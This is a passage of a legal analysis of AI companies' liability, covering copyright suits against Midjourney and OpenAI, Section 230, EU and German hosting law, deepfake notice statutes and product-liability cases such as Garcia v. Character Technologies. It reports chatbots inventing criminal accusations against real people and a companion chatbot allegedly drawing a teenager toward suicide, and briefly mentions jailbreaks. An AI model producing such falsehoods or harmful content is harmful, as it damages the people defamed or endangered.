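Midjourney followed OpenAI's example in July 2026 with a motion arguing that there is no evidence it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios, which now include Warner Bros., answered that their complaints are full of allegations of intent and that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney replied that the studios rely on unreasonable inferences and on other people's conduct, when the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which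 Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) notes that the motion was still pending in mid-October.

The studios can hardly argue that an image generator has no lawful use, so their contributory claim depends on inducement. Their best evidence would resemble Grokster's pursuit of Napster users, such as Midjourney advertisements featuring the studios' characters. Without such evidence, it would not be enough to prove that Midjourney knew people were generating images of Chewbacca and did not install a filter.

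#### How other courts are reading the decision

Two early rulings, both described in Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026), suggest that *Cox* may protect technology companies less than it first appears to. In each, the judge assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true.

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors challenged NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models. The toolkit as a whole has lawful uses, but the authors focused on a few small programs within it that allegedly did nothing except download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The judge allowed the claim to continue because those programs might have no lawful use. The same approach may work against image models. A general model clearly has lawful uses, but a small add-on trained only to reproduce one studio's character might not.

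In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer said Twitter had ignored all of the more than 100 takedown notices he had sent. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion, under which doing nothing is not inducement, and Twitter has lawful uses. Ochoa reads *Cox* to mean that even knowing about specific infringing files is not enough for liability unless the defendant took some step to promote infringement. If other judges follow *Grecco*, a company that ignores specific notices will be worse off than one that responds half-heartedly, and knowledge will again matter, as evidence of intent.

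### Vicarious liability

The Supreme Court did not change vicarious liability, and lower courts still treat it separately, as in Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v Meta Platforms Inc et al* (2026). Vicarious liability depends on control and direct profit rather than knowledge, so a dance hall owner can be liable for a band's unlicensed songs without having heard them.

A company that hosts a model will struggle to deny control, while a developer that only offers downloads can deny it much more credibly.

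Profit is the harder element to prove against a hosted service. The Fourth Circuit cleared Cox on this ground because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The record companies showed that file sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic and that some frequent infringers paid more for faster connections. The court reasoned that people also buy fast connections for lawful streaming and games, and it found no evidence that the chance to infringe had attracted customers to Cox or made them pay more.

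Midjourney likewise denies profiting from infringement. Graphic Policy responds that the company had revenue of $200 million in 2023, but that figure doesn't show why people subscribed. A survey of subscribers, or records of how many prompts name famous characters, would be far more informative. Profit from infringement would be easy to show if an app sold a "movie character" package.

### Who made the copy?

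The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue technology companies that "do not themselves infringe". Whether an AI company itself infringes depends partly on who made the copy. Many American courts hold a defendant directly liable only if its own action caused the copying, a requirement they call volitional conduct. They do not consider whether the defendant meant to infringe.

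A federal trial court in California introduced this requirement in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a case about an internet provider whose system automatically copied users' messages. The leading appeals decision is the Second Circuit's *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision let customers record programs on its servers by pressing a button at home. The court held that the customers made the recordings. It compared Cablevision to a shop where customers work the photocopier themselves, rather than one where an employee makes copies on request.

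Like a photocopier, an image generator responds automatically, and nobody at Midjourney chooses to draw Chewbacca when a user requests him. But a photocopier's customer brings the book to be copied, while the person who types "Chewbacca" may not own any pictures of him. The likeness comes from a model that the company trained on data it selected. Justice Scalia made a similar distinction in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), writing that video-on-demand services differ from copy shops because they choose the content.

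The comparison with a photocopier works better if the user supplies the protected work. A user who uploads a film still and asks for a sharper version has chosen what to copy, and the model contributes less. When a user runs a downloaded model on their own computer, it is hard to see how the developer could be the one making the picture, although the developer might still be liable for copying during training.

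The answer can also determine whether anyone has infringed. A fan who makes one picture of Chewbacca for a bedroom wall may have a fair-use defense, as the owners of video recorders did in *Sony*. If the fan has not infringed, Midjourney cannot be secondarily liable. A company that produces such pictures for paying customers has a weaker claim to fair use. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes the lawyer Randall McCarthy, who doubts that an unfinished output infringes, because users may alter it before using it. His argument helps users who do alter their pictures more than it helps a company that has already delivered a recognizable copy.

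Knowledge matters again when a court sets damages. A copyright owner can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A developer that ignored a studio's warnings could therefore owe much more than one that received none, even if both infringed directly.

### The Munich court and song lyrics

In November 2025 a German court ruled on who is liable for a chatbot's outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had found that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, either exactly or with small changes. The prompts were as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos".

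The Munich Regional Court held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics and that each output was a further copy. OpenAI argued that users were responsible because the lyrics appeared only when somebody asked for them. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), the court answered that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this". According to a press release reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and operated the models, and that the models determined the specific content of the outputs.

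OpenAI's knowledge played no part in this reasoning about responsibility. Fault did matter to the remedy, because German law allows an injunction without fault but awards damages only for intentional or negligent infringement. The court granted both. OpenAI must prevent further copies or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI* suggests that compliance may require output filters, since developers cannot easily remove lyrics from a trained model.

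The judgment is not final. OpenAI's appeal was still in progress on July 31, 2026, when the same court ruled largely for GEMA in a similar case against the music generator Suno, as the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). That decision is not final either.

The Munich court left open the possibility that users could be responsible. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that an operator can lose control of the process if a user "provokes" the output, which a simple prompt does not do. This test is more flexible than asking who triggered the copying, because it depends on how much the user contributed. It could also help OpenAI in cases like the one in New York, where the company says some of the publishers' examples came from prompts that quoted long passages of the articles. A person who pastes in half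 an article to obtain the other half has done much more to produce the copy than one who asks for a song's chorus.

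## Platform law: knowledge that comes from notice

To keep its copyright safe harbor, a host must remove an infringing file once it learns about the infringement, usually from the copyright owner's notice. The idea that a distributor's liability should depend on knowing what it distributes is older than the internet, and the best-known American case on it concerns a bookshop.

Eleazar Smith owned a bookshop in Los Angeles, where a city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the bookseller did not know what the book contained. A court sentenced Smith to jail. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It reasoned that a bookseller who could be jailed for the contents of any book in his shop would stock only books he had inspected. Since nobody can inspect very many, customers would lose access to lawful books along with the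 obscene ones. The Court did not decide how much a bookseller must know, but it noted that prosecutors could prove knowledge from the circumstances, without a witness who had seen him reading the book.

Defamation law has a similar rule, called distributor liability. A newspaper that prints a false accusation is a publisher and is liable for it as if it had made the accusation itself. A bookshop, library or newsstand is a distributor, and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. The obvious way to prove such knowledge is to show that the distributor had received a letter of complaint.

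The reasoning in *Smith* applies partly to image generators. Strict liability would give a developer a reason to block every flagged request, and with the less accurate classifier in the earlier example, that would mean refusing more than 100 harmless requests for each prohibited one. But Smith would have had to read his stock himself, while software can check every request before the model generates an image.

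### Why moderation once increased a service's risk

Two New York cases applied the rule to early online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a business sued CompuServe over statements in a gossip newsletter on one of its forums. An outside company wrote the newsletter and uploaded it without review by CompuServe. A federal judge compared the service to a library and ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

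In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user of Prodigy's financial message board accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Users posted about 60,000 messages a day, too many for Prodigy's staff to read. But Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families, used software to screen out offensive words, and let "board leaders" delete messages. A state judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, so it could be liable for a message that none of its employees had seen. The ruling put services that removed some harmful posts at greater legal risk than services that removed none.

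Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under its main provision, nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Courts soon held that Section 230 protects a service even after a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had advertised T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and repeatedly asked AOL to act. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred distributor liability too, because a service that was liable after notice would delete whatever anyone complained about. An American host can therefore leave up a user's post that it knows is defamatory. But Section 230 does not affect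 federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it is no defense to a federal prosecution over abuse images.

### Who provided the output?

Massachusetts judges recently set out the test for this protection in a case about Instagram, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* explains. A defendant must show that:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
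2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information;
3. another "information content provider" supplied that information.

The third requirement is the hardest for AI companies to meet. The act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a user and a company can both qualify. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A website does so if it deletes the word "not" from a user's message saying that someone did not steal a painting, but not if it merely corrects the user's spelling.

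A company can most easily defend its chatbot's output when the chatbot quotes a newspaper word for word, because the newspaper supplied the sentence and the chatbot passed it on much as a search engine would. The company could not make this argument if the model had invented the quotation.

Summaries are harder because the harmful part can come from either the source or the model. It comes from the source if a newspaper falsely accuses someone of theft and the chatbot repeats the accusation in fewer words, but from the model if the chatbot leaves out a "not" or merges two people with the same name. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that Google's AI summaries involve editorial discretion like a newspaper's. That is a reason to treat Google as responsible, but Section 230 was meant to let services edit without becoming liable, so editing alone should not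 decide the matter. Courts have yet to rule on summaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026).

In the classmate example, the pupil supplied the photograph and the idea, and the model drew the naked body. The photograph was lawful when he uploaded it, and the model added the part that makes the result unlawful. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the app company is therefore at least partly responsible for developing the picture, even if the pupil is more to blame. That holds even though the company could argue that it offered a neutral tool and that the pupil alone chose to misuse it.

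The company's position is weakest when a user asks an ordinary question and the model answers by falsely accusing someone of a crime, as ChatGPT did with Mark Walters. The user didn't make the accusation, and neither did any of the millions of people who wrote the training data. The Hoover Institution's description of *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, states flatly that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

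### AI-written advertisements

The clearest ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, in which investors said they had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's advertising tool, Advantage+ Creative, had used generative AI to produce some of the advertisements' text and images.

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage of the case. In his example, a scammer asks Meta's tool for an advertisement promising enormous weekly returns. If the tool adds a line such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", Meta created that line, even though the scammer inspired it.

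On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, which concerned similar scams. Those plaintiffs complained that scammers had used their likenesses in false endorsements and that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers had made the advertisements and Meta's tools had only distributed them.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026), lawyers at the firm Katten, dispute the distinction. They argue that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, so it is as neutral as a tool that chooses an audience. They are right about how the tool works, but a neutral tool can still write a false sentence, and the statute's test is who created the information.

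The argument about knowledge is more persuasive. A company that merely helps a scammer is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud, but one that created the advertisement may be directly liable for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, which does not require intent. Classifying Meta as the creator could therefore remove both the protection and the need to prove knowledge.

Judge Seeborg also had to consider what Meta knew, because the investors accused it of aiding and abetting fraud. He thought even a "cursory look" would have aroused suspicion. Meta replied that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim "it had no idea what was going on". Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticizes this as a superficial treatment of when a machine's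 information counts as knowledge. The criticism is fair, because software is often the only way to review millions of items, and delegating review to it differs from deliberately avoiding the facts.

On June 11, the judge nonetheless dismissed the investors' suit under a 1998 statute that bars many class actions under state law over false statements about securities. To get around Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped create the false statements, and that argument brought their case within the 1998 statute. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July. That statute covers only securities, so it would not stop a claim over a sexual deepfake or a defamatory answer. But the March ruling is still only one trial judge's view of unproven allegations.

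### Chatbot companies after a complaint

In some newer chatbot cases, companies have not raised Section 230. Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly harmed minors, had not done so by October 2025, according to a commentator Fortune (2025) interviewed. Google also did not rely on it when asking a Delaware court to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, the activist who had earlier settled with Meta.

Starbuck alleges that he publicly complained in December 2023 about false statements by Google's chatbot. A Google employee contacted him that day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had submitted her resignation the day before. He sent further written notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025, which Google's legal department received. He is suing over 22 later outputs, from August 14 to October 17, which falsely linked him to sexual assaults, a shooting and the attack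 on the Capitol.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit on July 24. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove that the people responsible for the outputs had the state of mind that *Sullivan* requires. The judge thought that Starbuck's notices to the legal department might have reached those people and that they might have done nothing. Walters, by contrast, had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the false statement about him.

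In Delaware, a claim only has to be conceivable at this stage, so the ruling is little guide to who will win. The judge did not know exactly what the notices contained. Google's chatbot had also told Starbuck that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 people. The judge accepted for now that this might be true, though a chatbot that invents criminal records could easily have invented the number too.

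A defendant that relies on Section 230 may have to litigate for longer before a higher court considers that defense. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in August that a company cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will face long and expensive suits. For AI companies, a longer suit also gives plaintiffs more opportunity to obtain the test results and complaint records that show what employees knew.

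### European hosting law

The European Union's Digital Services Act protects hosts on stricter terms. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material it stores at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge of the material. If the claim is for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once a host has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps the protection only if it promptly removes the material or blocks access to it. Under this rule, AOL would have had to act on Zeran's complaints.

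Under Article 16, a notice gives the host actual knowledge only if it is precise and well-founded enough for a careful host to recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The classmate's mother could meet this standard by sending the address of the picture and her daughter's age. A company's complaint about a bad review may not meet it, because the host cannot tell whether the review is true.

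Article 7 deals with the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* created. A host does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal material, in good faith and with care. But if it finds something illegal, it knows about it and must act. Under Article 8, governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

All of this concerns material that a user provided. The pupil provided a photograph and a line of text, but the app company's system produced the sexual image. Article 6 can protect the company for storing that image in the pupil's gallery, but it is much less likely to protect the company for making it.

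### A German court on Google's summaries

A Munich court applied this distinction to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A search for a publishing house's name and the German word for "scam" returned an answer that began "Yes" and accused the publisher of dishonest practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

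PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the publishers' lawyer sent Google a warning letter and an email on February 2, 2026. Google answered that it could not process the email and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the lawyer completed. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on February 24.

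German courts had long treated search engines as indirect contributors to other people's wrongs, liable only after notice of an obvious violation. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the court held Google directly responsible instead and ordered it to stop making most of the accusations. It gave three main reasons:

1. The summaries used their own words and structure.
2. They made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources.
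3. The publishers could not sue the owners of those sources, who had never made the accusations, so a rule limited to obvious violations would leave some victims without a remedy.

The court concluded that the summaries were Google's own content, outside the protection of Article 6. It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links, reasoning that a person who makes a false statement remains responsible for it even if others could disprove it.

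The second and third reasons are the strongest. An invented accusation has no other author, which is also why Section 230 is unlikely to cover it. The first reason applies more broadly, because every summary uses its own words, even one that faithfully repeats a source's mistake.

Notice may still matter under the court's approach. The judges left open whether Google should have to check a summary only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. They rejected limiting the duty to obvious violations, since Google could compare its summary with the linked pages without contacting anyone. The order required no proof of fault, and the publishers had not asked for damages in these proceedings.

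Other German courts disagree about who makes such statements. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a Berlin court declined on June 1 to treat AI summaries as the search operator's own commercial communication. The court thought users understood that the text came from other websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling. Germany's Federal Court of Justice can consider the question in an appeal from Hamm, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). Google told The Decoder in June that the Munich decision was not yet final.

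Schneier calculates that an error rate of about 10% across five trillion searches a year would mean 16,000 wrong summaries every second. This overstates the number of defamatory summaries, because not every search produces a summary and most errors defame nobody. But even a much smaller number would be too many for employees to check by hand, so a company that is responsible for summaries before it receives notice has to rely on automated checks.

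### American notice duties

American law has added notice duties for sexual images. Besides its criminal offenses, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a procedure, which works as follows:

1. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed written request. It must contain enough information to locate the image, a brief statement that the person did not consent, and contact details.
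2. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image.
3. Within the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".
4. If it does not comply, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against it.

A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable for the mistake. This makes quick removal the safest choice, though it does some harm to people whose lawful pictures attract false complaints. In the classmate example, the app company must respond if it runs a public gallery that falls within the act, but its duty covers only published images, not requests that its model has yet to answer.

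Under California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, businesses that supply deepfake pornography sites can be liable after receiving notice. The law allows victims to sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, the making or disclosure of sexual deepfakes. It presumes that a business is liable if it receives evidence of a site's violations and is still providing a service that enables the site to operate more than 30 days later. This could apply to a hosting company, a payment processor or the developer of the model the site uses. Because the notice concerns a customer rather than a particular picture, acting on it can prevent pictures that have not been made yet. The presumption applies only if the site's primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes, so it does not cover a general image app that pupils misuse.

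Federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A provider must report as soon as reasonably possible once it has actual knowledge of facts that indicate an apparent offense. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material.

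A duty to search could make prosecutions harder. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches because the law compels it may count as the government's agent. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude what it found. But without such a duty, a provider that never looks has much less to report than one with good classifiers.

### Why a notice is less useful against the next picture

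If the mother finds the picture in the app's gallery and sends the company a link, an employee can remove the picture and store its digital fingerprint. Many fingerprinting systems will then recognize a copy even if the pupil has resized or compressed it.

But if he runs the same prompt with a new seed, the new picture has a different fingerprint. At one picture every 30 seconds, he could make 5,760 more, none of them an identical copy, in the 48 hours that the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows for removing the first. The delay before a complaint also matters. Plaintiffs in the Grok suits reported altered images to X only after Grok had made and posted them, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

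False statements vary in the same way. If Starbuck told Google about a false statement concerning the Capitol riot and the chatbot later invented a shooting, Google could say that it had never known of the second falsehood. Starbuck could answer that Google knew its chatbot kept inventing crimes about him. Starbuck's argument treats notice as knowledge about a person rather than a sentence, which suits a generative model better. The Munich court similarly refused to consider the matter settled when the original summaries disappeared, because Google's system might produce the accusations again.

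In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove equivalent posts as well as identical ones. The message must be essentially unchanged, and the host must not have to assess each post itself. This works reasonably well for a repeated insult. Two sexual pictures of the same girl may be equivalent to anyone who knows her, but software would have to recognize her face in different poses to match them.

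The app company could try that, but it would have to keep a record of the girl's face and compare it with every photograph that users upload, including class photographs and pictures from her own family. Closing the pupil's account would take less work and intrude less on other people, though he could open another. Even without a notice, the company could also refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, which would protect classmates whose parents have never written to it.

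### Duties before any notice

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires many services to act before they receive notice of illegal content. A service where users can encounter one another's content must assess the risk that people will use it for illegal content, including child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. It must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds. Notice still matters, because the service must also have systems to remove illegal content quickly once it becomes aware of it.

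A service must carry out a new risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its design, without waiting for harm or complaints. If a social network plans to add a button that edits other people's photographs, its managers must consider how users might abuse the button before they launch it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

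The duty is to take proportionate measures, so one illegal picture does not prove a breach. Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a service that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the corresponding duty. This gives companies more certainty than the undefined "state of the art" in the German study of criminal intent. But the codes can fall behind the technology, for example if a recommended measure recognizes only known images.

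Victims cannot claim damages under these duties, and enforcement depends on Ofcom having the staff and evidence to act. The Digital Services Act has a similar but narrower system that requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks.

As Parliament passed it in 2023, the British act also fits some generators poorly. Its duties on illegal content cover search services and services where users share content. An image app with a public gallery qualifies, but one that shows each picture only to the person who requested it may not. If the app that made the picture in the classmate example does not qualify, the chat service would have to assess the risk that pupils share sexual deepfakes, but the app would not.

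## Negligence and product liability: what a maker should have known

The classmate could sue the company behind the image app for negligence even if no regulator covers the app and nobody has ever sent the company a notice. She would need to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her a kind of harm for which courts award damages. She would not need to prove that anyone at the company knew about her.

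Constructive knowledge matters first in deciding whether a maker owed a duty of care. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), an electricity company's employee marked where it was safe to dig, and a man's trenching machine then struck a live cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce it, even if they could not have predicted exactly how an accident would happen. A company that offers an app for editing photographs of people can foresee that some users will make fake nude images of their classmates, because newspapers have reported many such cases.

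A court then considers what a reasonable company would have done about the risk. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

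Suppose the app makes a million pictures a month, 100 of them prohibited. A filter costing $2,000 a month would block 95 of those, along with 100 harmless pictures. Even if each wrongly blocked picture costs its user a dollar, the filter costs about $22 for each prohibited picture it stops. A sexual image of a child does far more harm than that, so leaving the filter out is careless. Having people check every picture at 50 cents each would cost $500,000 a month and stop at most five more prohibited pictures, which is at least $100,000 for each one. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether the company has to provide that review.

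### The three kinds of product defect

In a product liability case, the court examines the product rather than the maker's conduct. The American Law Institute summarized the American rules in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which courts often follow but do not have to.

| Defect | Test | Must the risk be foreseeable? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. | No | A server error switches off the app's filter for some users. |
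| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe. | Yes | The app has no output filter. |
| Warnings | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe. | Yes | An app for children does not tell parents that it can produce sexual images. |

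Under the Restatement, product liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. If an image model produces an illegal picture because of an unlucky seed, a court would more likely treat the problem as a design defect than a manufacturing defect, even though the developer never wanted that picture, because every copy of the model has the same weights and works as the developer built it.

#### A missing output filter

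Under the design test, the classmate could propose an output filter as the reasonable alternative. The risk was foreseeable, and the app company would struggle to argue that a filter was impractical because other companies already use them.

The parents suing in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this helps show that a safer design was feasible, although recognizing song lyrics is easier than judging whether a distressed person is in danger.

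The classmate would also have to show that the filter would probably have stopped her picture. If the best available filter caught only 40% of such pictures, the company might have been careless to omit it and still avoid liability, because her picture would probably have got through anyway. But if someone saved the picture, an expert can run the filter on it to check whether it would have been caught, a direct test that most accident victims don't have.

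Users can remove an output filter from a model whose weights they can download. A plaintiff would therefore do better to propose filtering sexual images out of the training data, as Stability AI said it had done for one version of Stable Diffusion.

#### Consumer expectations and warnings

Some states, including Florida and California, do not always require an alternative design. A plaintiff there can argue instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the *Raine* plaintiffs make this argument. The test depends on what consumers expect rather than on what the maker could foresee, so it is closer to true strict liability. It works well when a product's dangers surprise its users, but it is harder to apply to deliberate misuse like the pupil's, because he got the picture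 he expected. The girl was not a consumer of the app, though Florida also allows foreseeable bystanders to sue.

Warnings do little to prevent deliberate misuse either. A notice that the app can produce sexual images might persuade a parent to keep a child away from it, but it would not stop the pupil, and the classmate would never see the notice.

### An expert's knowledge and the hindsight dispute

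A maker cannot defend itself by saying that its staff had never heard of a danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held manufacturers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with scientific research and test their products. Under that standard, the developer of an image model would have to keep up with research on how people get around filters.

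Courts have disagreed about dangers that even an expert could not have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers sued asbestos companies for failing to warn them. The companies answered that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow this defense, for three reasons:

- Makers can spread the cost of injuries among their customers through higher prices.
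- Liability for unknown dangers encourages makers to invest in safety research.
- Juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court limited *Beshada* to its own facts. The plaintiff had gray teeth because she had taken an antibiotic as a small child. The court held that a drug maker had to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, but it required the maker to prove that the information had not been reasonably available. It added that a maker may have to warn of dangers it discovers after the sale.

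Most American courts now reject the *Beshada* rule. The best argument against it is that nobody can warn of a danger that nobody can discover. Its defenders can answer that a danger may remain undiscovered because the maker paid for too little research. *Feldman* partly addresses this by requiring the company, which holds the test records, to explain why it did not know of the danger.

The dispute matters little for sexual deepfakes, which developers have known about for years, but it matters more for a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. If a user finds a jailbreak that no researcher has described, the developer could be liable under *Beshada* for the first picture anyone makes with it. Under *Feldman*, the developer could avoid liability by proving that reasonable testing would not have revealed the jailbreak. Once the jailbreak has spread across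 the internet, a developer that still hosts the model can no longer claim that nobody could have known about it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. The app was then rated suitable for children of 12. According to the complaint, he fell in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, became withdrawn and left his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

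In May 2025, the judge let most of the case continue, assuming for now that Garcia's allegations were true. On negligence, Garcia argued that the company's control over its app gave it a duty to prevent Sewell from harming himself. The judge found no authority for this, because such a duty normally requires custody of the person, as a hospital has of a patient. But the judge did find a duty under *McCain*, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. Garcia had alleged, for example, that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. That warning concerned users in general, but the duty did not require the defendants to foresee what would happen to Sewell.

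The judge also let the product claims continue, but only if they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had chatbots that imitated human mannerisms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as extending the reasoning in earlier cases about addictive social media.

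Another claim relied on a Florida criminal statute against simulating sexual acts online for a viewer under 16. The simulation must be intentional, but it is enough that the defendant should have known the viewer's age. Garcia argued that violating this statute was negligence in itself. The judge allowed the claim because neither side had properly argued whether a chatbot's messages can simulate a sexual act, so the ruling gives little guidance on that point.

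Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

#### Google as a supplier

Google had not released the app, but Garcia argued that it had supplied a component. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

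1. The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
2. The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration caused the defect that did the harm.

Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, contributed intellectual property and supplied the processors without which the app could not have existed. The judge thought these allegations, if true, could make Google liable, but said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

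The judge also allowed Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge. Garcia relied on Google's internal reports about the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier model that Character Technologies' founders had worked on at Google. The judge thought the reports could show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The judge distinguished *Taamneh*, where Twitter had offered everyone the same service, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

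The finding on knowledge seems generous to Garcia, because a report on one company's model is only indirect evidence of what that company knew about another company's app. The emphasis on processors is also troubling, because if renting them out counts as supplying a component, almost every large cloud company is a component maker. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the heartbreaking facts and unfamiliar technology confused the judge.

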